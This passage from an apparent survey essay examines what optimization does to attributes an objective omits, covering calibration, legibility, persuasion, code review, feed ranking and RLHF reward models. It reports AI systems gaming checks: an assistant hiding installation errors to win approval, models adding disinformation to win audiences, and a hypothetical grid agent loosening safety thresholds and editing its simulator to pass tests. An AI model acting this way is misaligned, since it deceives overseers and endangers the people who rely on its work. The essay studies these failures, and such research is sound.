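The field evidence comes from people, who get tired, have scruples and can think of only a limited number of ways to meet a target. It is good evidence that rewards can draw effort away from whatever they omit, but weak evidence of how much effort a machine would divert. People also disagree about whether the forces that restrain firms would restrain AI systems, as Grace's comparison with corporations suggests.

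The law restrains a firm because fines reduce its profits and executives fear prison. A planning program has no money to lose and doesn't fear prison, but its owner can be liable for the damage it does, which gives the owner a reason to change the program's instructions. Liability then works like Pigou's tax, except that it falls on the owner instead of the program. It works only if someone can trace the harm to the program and the owner can still change what the program does. The threat of damages is much weaker if the harm could exceed the owner's total assets.

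Competition protects people who can leave. If drivers can easily find other jobs, a company can cut their rest only so far before they quit, whether a manager or a program writes the schedule. The people asleep along the route can't put that pressure on the company, and competition may even hurt them if a company that sends fewer vans at night loses customers to one that sends more.

The staff's own values may be the hardest restraint to replace. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital that twice drew attention to failures in its heart and lung transplant program, and suspended the work before the government acted. They also warn that targets can wear down such honesty as staff learn that it can hurt them. Training can apparently give an AI system something similar, as when GPT-4o refused to infect people with tumors for research, but people disagree about how reliable such values would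 be in a more capable system under strong pressure to score well. Simpler optimizers have no such values. A company that replaces its dispatchers with a scheduling program loses the people who might have refused to send out an exhausted driver.

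## What has been observed in trained and deployed systems?

Hong and colleagues could attribute a drop in quality at the Fujian factories to a bonus because they had inspected goods beforehand and the same workers also spent a day without the bonus. Studies of AI systems rarely include both comparisons. Many find that a system does well at what its developers reward and poorly at something else, which could be true even if the reward didn't cause the poor performance.

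### What would count as evidence

Suppose the parcel company suspects that its planning program is wearing out the drivers. They may have been tired before the program arrived, so the company would have to measure their rest before and after letting the program search harder for fast schedules. It would need the same measurements from depots where the program hadn't changed, in case a busy season had tired everyone. Rest would also have to be missing from both the objective and the constraints.

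A fall in drivers' rest could still have another explanation. If only the recorded delivery times improved, the program had found a loophole. If the company asked only a dozen drivers, the fall could be noise. If experienced drivers had left, the company would be comparing different people. The company could learn more by adding rest to the objective. If rest then recovered and deliveries hardly slowed, omitting rest had caused the fall, even though there was little trade-off between rest and speed.

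### Confidence in answers

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this standard. It studies reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Developers commonly train such models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward leaves out *calibration*, the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

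The researchers compared a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, before training, after training with the right-or-wrong reward, and after training with a reward that also covered calibration. They trained one set of models on math problems and another on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of these questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, then calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

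| Practiced on | Tested on | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward that includes calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph questions | Paragraph questions | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Paragraph questions | Six other question sets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Math | Math | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Math | Five other question sets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

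With the right-or-wrong reward, calibration got worse only on unfamiliar kinds of question, by 0.06 and 0.04. It improved on familiar questions, but this is less impressive than it looks. A model that always states full confidence has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. After training on the paragraph questions, the model got 37% of them wrong and had an error of 0.37, and on the other question sets it got 46% wrong and had an error of 0.46. It had apparently learned to state near certainty about everything, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its average confidence before training had already been about 93%, judging by the same figures. The omitted variable, confidence, therefore did go to an extreme, as in Russell's sentence, but it started so close to the extreme that little calibration was lost.

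The calibration term subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Under the right-or-wrong reward, its average reward is 0.6 whatever confidence it states. With the added term, the average is 0.2 if it states 100% confidence and 0.36 if it states 60%. On familiar questions, this term removed most of the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Leaving calibration out of the reward is therefore a good explanation for the overconfidence, but there is little trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The main drawback was longer answers, because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Without that analysis, answers to the paragraph questions were only about a fifth longer than under the right-or-wrong reward,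 and the calibration error was still only 0.09.

The form of the added term matters. Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty, another standard measure of calibration, can reward deliberate mistakes. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt with honest confidence would score about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

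### Readable reasoning

A reward for correct answers also leaves out whether anyone can follow the reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to restore lost legibility, by which they mean how clear and easy to check the reasoning is. They train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions are correct. A larger model alternates between a "helpful" role, in which it must produce correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" role, in which it must produce wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

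As training went on, people working under time limits got better at checking the helpful solutions and worse at checking the sneaky ones. The first result suggests that legibility, like calibration, can recover once the objective includes it. The second is a reason to be careful about how legibility is rewarded, because a reward for convincing a checker can also produce errors that are harder to spot.

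Leaving clarity out of the reward may have caused the original loss. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model has no incentive to keep the steps before it clear, and it may find shortcuts that work for it but confuse a reader. The loss matters most when people rely on the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

### Truthfulness in front of an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the reward comes from an audience that can't check the facts. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and another language model, playing 20 different people, chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict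 the audience's comments.

A separate model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and news articles, and flagged problems. The table shows the results of the second method. The gain in wins is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Flagged problem | Qwen, gain in wins | Qwen, share flagged | Llama, gain in wins | Llama, share flagged |
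| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 points | 0.9% to 1.3% | 5.9 points | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 points | 26.7% to 29.9% | 4.9 points | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 points | 5.7% to 7.2% | 4.9 points | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behavior | 7.5 points | 1.6% to 1.9% | 2.4 points | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 points | 1.7% to 4.8% | 2.4 points | 7.8% to 5.5% |

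Nine of the ten shares rose, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The Llama version with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation.

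The gain in wins was real for at least one version. When people chose between sales pitches by the trained and untrained Llama, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. This would be a loophole if the developers had meant the audience's choice to measure how good a message is, but not if the objective is simply to persuade.

It is less clear that competition caused the falsehoods. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentions, and a shopper might like that detail. But another changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, which would hardly win over readers. Qwen's misrepresentation also rose by between 40% and 57%, depending on the method, although its sales pitches hardly won more often. Perhaps the training made the models more careless with facts in general. Training a model on messages picked at random,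 instead of on the winners, would help separate these explanations. Llama's social media posts won more often while containing less disinformation, so gaining an audience's approval doesn't always make a model less truthful.

### Code that passes its tests

Developers can check automatically whether a program works, but checking whether other people will be able to maintain it is harder. The evaluation group METR has twice compared test results with human judgment. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the projects' own tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its attempts. Reviewers examined 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and found that the projects couldn't have accepted any of them without changes. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each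 of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for such tasks.

In the second study, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five AI models. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written ones, so their judgments are noisy. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' changes was about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores.

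Loopholes don't explain much of this gap. In the first study, METR threw out attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online, and checked that the agent hadn't tailored its code to the tests in any of the others. Overly strict tests don't explain the gap either. Tests written for one particular change can reject other valid solutions, as OpenAI points out in an analysis of coding benchmarks, but that would make test scores too low, and here they look too high. METR also found such a rejection in only one of the 27 tasks it checked.

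But neither study measured whether training a model to pass tests made its code worse in other ways. If there were such a trade-off, solutions that passed should have had more of the other flaws than those that failed. In the first study, three of the four passing solutions had poor documentation, compared with 89% of the failing ones. Formatting problems were about equally common, affecting 75% of passing solutions and 73% of failing ones. The samples are very small, but they show no sign of a trade-off.

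Code quality, which the tests don't measure, was the main improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Across models, though, it seems to have improved more slowly than what the tests do measure, if there is a difference at all. METR estimates that the rate at which maintainers accepted the models' code rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

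### Ranking by engagement

Social media feeds are the closest real counterpart to the content recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper. Platforms rank posts by how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger on them, and give little weight to whether the user is glad to have seen them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated both sets in random order without being told which was which. Because every user rated both sets, differences between users can't explain the results.

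The tweets that the engagement-ranking algorithm chose were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users felt worse about their opponents after reading them. They also wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, though they slightly preferred its choices across all tweets, by 0.06.

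A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the values that 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, said they held with those expressed in the posts they could see. It covered 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. Posts from accounts people followed tended to reflect their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended slightly against them, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and it disappeared for Republicans in a replication.

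These results may be partly due to faulty measurement rather than omission. People like and repost things that fit their values, but they often reply to posts to argue. X's published formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the platform treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it is misinterpreting its users' behavior. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a feedback loop, in which people who argue with a post are shown more posts like it, but they haven't tested this causally. Their data on users' own behavior cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people.

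Random assignment gives stronger evidence about what a feed does to its users. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), who randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm used the platform more and moved toward conservative positions on several issues, though their party loyalties didn't detectably change. The algorithm also gave less space to traditional news outlets.

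A shift in political opinion isn't a loss in itself, and people will disagree about whether this one was good. The experiment matters here mainly because it shows that some changes an optimizer causes can last after it is turned off. Turning the algorithm off had little effect, and users kept following the conservative activists they had begun to follow while it was on.

Reducing hostility may not reduce engagement very much. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others in which moving hostile posts further down the feed didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts. Milli and colleagues also reordered each user's tweets by how much the user said they wanted them. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they had fewer posts from the other side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same, so people's stated wishes are also an incomplete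 objective. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the drop in posts from the other side.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The target covered only the number of completed changes, so one might expect their quality to collapse.

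Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, while the share that the company later had to undo stayed flat, as did later fixes. New staff don't explain the increase, because developers who were there throughout raised their output slightly more. Developers also don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the typical change grew from 35 to 61 lines. He et al. compared developers before and after they started using AI, and with colleagues who hadn't started, and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Two stricter methods give smaller and less certain estimates.

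The pressure showed up in code review, where the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Here the omitted attribute did compete with the objective for a resource, the reviewers' time. But because there were three times as many pull requests, the number that a human reviewed still more than doubled.

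Whether this did harm depends on what review is for. If it is meant to catch errors, the flat rate of undone changes is reassuring, though that rate is a coarse measure and some faults take years to appear. But developers also learn how the code works by reviewing each other's changes, and automated review can't replace that. Human review fell for everyone at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, and AI is the likely but unproven cause. There were other downsides too. Spending per pull request on the company's main AI tool rose more than tenfold in nine months, and work outside normal hours grew from 7% to 11% of activity.

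The evidence on code review is mixed. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI-written changes add to the review burden and can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured review directly in 2,135 open-source repositories. Human reviewers checked AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a typical gap of about eight percentage points. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so much of it probably reflects who submitted the changes rather than how reviewers treated AI-written code.

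More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised software releases. A company that counts only pull requests could miss this difference. The finding doesn't show that the software got worse, since the extra work may have been stuck at a later stage, such as testing or deciding what to build.

### How often and how badly

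These studies can't establish how often optimization damages what an objective omits. Researchers tend to measure attributes they expect to suffer, and conspicuous failures, such as the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, get the most attention. Even in this selection, declines are common but far from universal. Calibration got worse in two of four tests with the right-or-wrong reward, and flagged content increased in nine of ten comparisons. Users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less but its tweets overall slightly more. The software company's changes did not get worse as human review decreased.

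The measured losses are typically modest, at a few percentage points or a fraction of a standard deviation. The 21-point fall in human review is one of the largest. A percentage increase can look dramatic when a problem was rare, but even a small rise can matter on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

Several of the losses could also be repaired with little or no harm to the measured objective. Models became better calibrated with almost no drop in accuracy, and feeds could become less hostile without getting fewer likes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, any such repair would lower an exact maximizer's score. These results therefore suggest that the systems are still far from an exact maximum, or that the omitted attribute never competed with the objective.

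These results are not evidence of unlimited loss, and most of the measures couldn't show it, because a share of false posts can't exceed 100% and a calibration error can't exceed 1. The training was also fairly light. El and Zou, for example, went through their training examples only once. As the examples of substitutes and complements showed, small early losses don't reliably predict how much harm heavier optimization would do.

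## Do reward models learned from people escape the problem?

People can often tell which of two results is better even when they couldn't list everything that matters. A manager comparing two delivery schedules might reject the one with a sixteen-hour shift, even though nobody had mentioned rest. A *reward model* is trained on many such judgments to score a system's outputs, and developers then use its scores as the objective. This procedure, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), is a standard step in turning language models into assistants.

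### From comparisons to an objective

The system first produces two outputs for the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices or more. They then build a model that reads an output and returns a single number, r. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers output B to output A:

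P(B over A) = e^(r(B)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

If B scores 2 and A scores 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses B over A is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities the same.

Developers then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the usual objective as the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. If training fully maximizes this objective, each output's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β), where r is its score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* calls this "exponential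 tilting", and it is the same optimizer that Cross and colleagues define, with power k = 1/β. An extra point of score makes an output about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. RLHF therefore still optimizes an objective, sometimes very strongly, even though that objective is learned from people.

### The case that it escapes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about proxies that don't depend at all on some attributes. A reward model scores the whole output, so its score can depend on anything in it. If the score depends on every attribute but weights some of them wrongly, the model is a tradeoff proxy. Optimizing a tradeoff proxy can do harm, but it needn't drive any attribute to its minimum.

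Matthew Barnett makes a broader argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He distinguishes understanding human values from having an explicit function that gives the value of any outcome. A machine that only understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, openly told people which outcomes were good, nearly as reliably as an average person. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask such a model about any outcome and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He concluded that writers at MIRI had overestimated how hard it would be to specify such a function, though getting a machine to care about it was a separate problem.

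If Barnett is right, nobody has to list everything that matters. An instruction to do whatever the model rates highly is very short, but it covers values that nobody wrote down. Reward models can draw on the same knowledge, since developers usually build them from language models. In a comment on Barnett's post, Stephen McAleese argues that a reward model built this way "should contain everything the pretrained language model knows".

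Yudkowsky replied that knowing what people value is different from caring about it, and that good predictions help only a little with making a machine care. Barnett answered that he had already accepted that distinction. Much of the exchange is about what MIRI's writers used to believe, which has little bearing on whether reward models work.

One commenter on the post summarizes Barnett's position as a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. Another objects that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short. A third replies that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system and follow the system's reasoning. This is a good answer about speed and context, but it doesn't show that the model's judgments stay accurate when an optimizer searches for outputs the model will judge favorably. Vojta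 Kovarik, another commenter, accepts that language models already care about people's preferences, but asks whether this would hold under far more optimization pressure.

Barnett's claim about ordinary judgment has held up well in everyday use of current assistants. But judging an outcome that someone describes is easier than providing an objective for a strong search. A model that misjudges one output in a thousand may be more reliable than most people. Among 100,000 candidates, it still misjudges about 100, and a search for the highest score will tend to find the ones it overrates.

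### When an attribute never varies

Suppose managers' true score for a schedule is speed + 2 × drivers' rest. The company fits a reward model of the form a × speed + b × rest. Every schedule in the training comparisons has eight hours of rest, because the old planning program always allowed eight.

The model's scores for two such schedules differ by a × (difference in speed) + b × (8 − 8), and the second term is always zero. The company can learn that a = 1 from how often managers choose the faster schedule. But b = 2, b = 0 and b = −5 all fit those choices equally well, so more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help the company learn b.

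Many training methods shrink any weight that the data don't support, which gives b = 0. The reward model then omits rest, just as a written instruction to maximize speed would. Suppose the new program compares a schedule with a speed of 9 and five hours of rest to one with a speed of 6 and eight hours of rest. Managers would choose the slower schedule 95% of the time, but the reward model predicts that they would choose the faster one 95% of the time.

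If only a few comparisons differ in rest, the company can estimate only roughly how much managers value it, even if it knows almost exactly how much they value speed. For example, if rest differs by an hour in 10 of 10,000 comparisons and speed differs by one unit in the others, the standard error is about 0.02 for the speed weight and at least 0.6 for the rest weight.

This kind of gap is likely to affect the attributes that later optimization threatens, because the comparisons come from outputs the system produces before it starts optimizing the reward model. If the system hasn't yet found that cutting rest raises the score, few of those outputs will have unusually little rest.

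A reward model built from a language model doesn't have to start with b = 0, because the language model's training text contains plenty about exhausted drivers. The reward model may therefore give rest a sensible weight without any relevant comparisons, which is the best reason to think that Barnett's argument applies to reward models. But the comparisons still leave that weight unidentified, so they can't confirm or correct it.

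### When attributes move together

Now suppose that well-run depots are faster and also let their drivers rest more, so that each extra unit of speed in the comparisons comes with an extra hour of rest. The data then determine only the sum of the weights, a + b = 3. The correct weights, 1 and 2, fit perfectly, but so do 3 and 0. A method that penalizes large weights would produce 1.5 and 1.5. With those weights, the fast schedule with five hours of rest scores the same as the slower one that managers strongly prefer. With weights of 3 and 0, it scores nine points higher.

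*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for reward models that rely on accidental correlations like this one. In a related example, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Agents could confuse getting the coin with running to the right, because both earned the same reward.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how much damage such mistakes do. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. The comparisons came from a known true reward, and the models' inputs contained all the information needed to determine it. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

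| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards also scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so the robots hadn't simply failed to learn. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The reward model's inputs included joint angles and speeds that had nothing to do with the true reward, and removing them greatly improved the results.

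The feeding robot shows a different fault. In most training examples the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back nearly always brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon back instead of having it close to the mouth, and the robot learned to carry the spoon toward the back of the person's head, and even behind it. The reward model did take the spoon's position into account, but it had learned the wrong rule for positions that were rare in its training data.

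These reward models didn't start from language models, so they had no knowledge that food belongs in the mouth. A reward model with that knowledge would probably avoid this mistake. It would be less likely to avoid mistakes about subtler correlations, such as the one between a confident tone and a correct answer, because the text it learned from contains the same correlation.

### When people can't see the attribute

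A reward model that perfectly fits people's choices still leaves out whatever they couldn't see when choosing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. People compare the logs of its work. If they see no error, they can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install the software or tried, failed and hid the error messages.

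Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 5 and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. A failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because the user finds out later. An attempt succeeds one time in five. When people see a log with neither an error nor a success, they think a hidden failure and an untouched computer are equally likely, so they value the log at −3.

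| What the assistant does | Average score from the reward model | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the computer alone | −3 | 0 |
| Tries, and shows any error | −3 | −3 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −1.4 | −3.8 |

The highest-scoring behavior is the worst of the three for the user. The people in this example aren't careless, and they even suspect that a quiet log may hide a failure. The reward model has also correctly learned how they value each log.

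Lang and colleagues prove a general version. When people see everything and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, enough comparisons reveal the true value of every course of events, up to a constant that makes no difference. When people see only part of what happens, standard RLHF learns how good things look to them. If events fully determine what people see, a system that optimizes this appearance and falls short of the true optimum must make results look better than they are (*deceptive inflation*), sacrifice real value to make a good impression (*overjustification*), or both. An assistant that fills its logs with needless detail is an example of overjustification.

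The mismatch would disappear if people knew exactly how the system behaves and drew perfect inferences from that, but nobody evaluating a new system is in that position. Lang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2024 in which RLHF led to deceptive behavior when evaluators saw only part of the work or had limited time.

This is worse than an ordinary omission in that it can reward an optimizer for hiding the problem. If the objective is a manager's approval, and approval falls when the manager notices tired drivers, hiding their tiredness raises the score. Hiding it would not raise the score if the objective simply left out drivers' rest.

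### Why a good test result isn't enough

Developers can test a reward model on comparisons it wasn't trained on. But if rest differs in only 10 of 10,000 comparisons, a model that gets all ten wrong loses just 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Tien and colleagues found that some models with over 99% accuracy still led to poor behavior, and that higher test accuracy sometimes went with worse behavior. Cross and colleagues give an extreme example, a proxy that matches people's judgments almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst state.

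*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough test error guarantees low *regret*, the gap between the best achievable true reward and the true reward the trained system earns. But for any fixed error above zero, there are some realistic sets of test data on which a reward model can stay within that error and still cause high regret. This is because the test measures average error over typical outputs, and optimization concentrates on outputs that may be very rare in the test.

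The penalty for moving away from the reference model reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Suppose a bad output has a one in a million chance under the reference model, and the reward model overrates it while giving all other outputs the same score. The system will produce the bad output half the time if its score is about 14 points above the others with a penalty weight of β = 1, or about 1.4 points above them with β = 0.1.

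### How the true score rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. As optimization increased, the smaller models' scores for the outputs kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

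Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When the system generated several outputs and kept the one that scored highest on the reward model, the true gain followed the curve d(a − b·d), where a and b depend on the reward model. This gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(a − b·log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline.

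The study is good evidence that errors in a reward model grow under optimization, but it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving a value out. The large and small models were given the same text, so nothing in it was hidden from only one of them. The large model was itself a reward model, so the results couldn't reflect anything real people value that it left out.

Kwa and colleagues found in 2024 that whether a KL penalty works depends on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. If such errors are common enough, a system can earn an arbitrarily high score while staying close to the reference model and gaining nothing of real value. They tested existing reward models and didn't find errors of that kind.

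*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes features that remain when developers compress many values into a single score, such as long answers and deferential formatting. These features are easy for a reward model to detect and easier for a system to produce than better reasoning. In the logistic example, a ≠ 0 for such features even if people don't value them, because the features accompanied good answers in the comparisons.

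### Rubrics and constitutions

Developers increasingly replace human raters with a language model that judges outputs according to written instructions. A *rubric* lists criteria and how many points each is worth. A *constitution* states more general principles, such as being honest and avoiding harm, which the model interprets case by case.

A rubric partly brings back the original problem. If the company awards ten points for punctual deliveries, five for low fuel use and five for shifts within the legal limit, rest beyond the legal minimum earns no points. People can inspect the list and notice the gap, but someone still has to do so. A constitution that tells the judge to treat drivers decently doesn't need a separate line for rest, because it relies on the knowledge of human values that Barnett describes.

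Written principles can give weight to an attribute that never varied in any comparison, and can separate attributes that always varied together. They help less with attributes that are missing from the information the judge receives. A judge that receives only the schedule has no information about whether drivers sleep during their rest hours, however well it interprets the word "decently".

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, when a model acts as the judge, the objective becomes a compressed version of that model's approximation of human values and inherits its biases and blind spots. The paper lists grading by rubric among the settings where systems learn to exploit the evaluator. Shared blind spots are a particular risk when the judge and the system come from similar language models, since each is likely to miss what the other misses.

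### How much information does a safe objective need?

Marklund and colleagues argue that the source of an objective makes no difference to the basic problem, because a safe objective would need too much information about what people want. They count an objective learned from comparisons, one written in code and one derived from a constitution in the same way. Their lower bound is

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, ε).

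The left side is the mutual information between the proxy reward and the true reward, in bits. V is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe. ε is slightly more than the average true reward from strongly optimizing an objective unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect ε to be close to zero. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. D grows as ε shrinks, roughly in proportion to the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome.

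The other factor, 1/p, reflects uncertainty about the world. An outcome's *attainability* is the chance that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome. If every outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the objective has to identify about a million safe outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one.

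With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, D is about 4 bits, so at p = one in a million the objective needs at least 4 million bits. If developers choose which outputs to compare without knowing people's values, each choice supplies at most one bit, so they would need at least 4 million comparisons. That is a lot, but not impossible. Reducing ε to one in a billion raises D to only about 14 bits.

Marklund and colleagues estimate much larger numbers for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome here is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, and specifying one might take terabytes. Since any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, they suggest the objective would have to cover millions or billions of them.

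This estimate seems too high. Under the paper's own interpretation, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which can be very different from how many bits it takes to describe one. If safety depended on a thousand yes-or-no details in a terabyte of records, identifying a safe record would take about a thousand bits.

The bound also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Under this assumption, a manager who rejects a schedule with a twenty-hour shift gives the company no information about a schedule with a twenty-one-hour shift. Reward models are useful because people's values are related across outcomes, so their judgments of some outcomes help predict their judgments of others.

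Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, which divides outcomes into groups. Rewards are the same within each group and independent between groups, and p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that this needn't lower the bound much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no easier to reach than any one of them.

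That is the least favorable case for generalization. Suppose instead that a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, so the factor 1/p falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. Many safe results, such as a night without a power cut, can come about in a great variety of ways. The theorem is sound, but whether it requires a prohibitive amount of information depends mostly on how well values generalize, which is an assumption of the model.

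If the reward model uses the text that language models are trained on, that text also counts toward the total, and it contains far more about human values than any set of comparisons. The bound also applies only to objectives that score outcomes, so it doesn't cover a reward model that rejects certain actions regardless of their outcomes.

This matters in another of Marklund and colleagues' examples, where a coding agent manages an energy grid. Its objective counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and then it changes the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The number of outages would look excellent until the blackout happened, but an engineer who compared the agent's proposed changes would probably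 reject both of them. Marklund and colleagues accept that developers can fix any particular failure once they identify it, but they think there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

### Where the omissions go

A reward model can learn a value that nobody thought of in advance, which is an improvement on a written objective. But it can learn that value from people's choices only if the outputs they compare visibly differ in it and the difference affects somebody's choice. Otherwise, the reward model has to get the value from elsewhere. What it learns also depends on who makes the choices. If only managers compare schedules, a resident's lost sleep counts only as far as managers care about it, and adding more managers won't change that.

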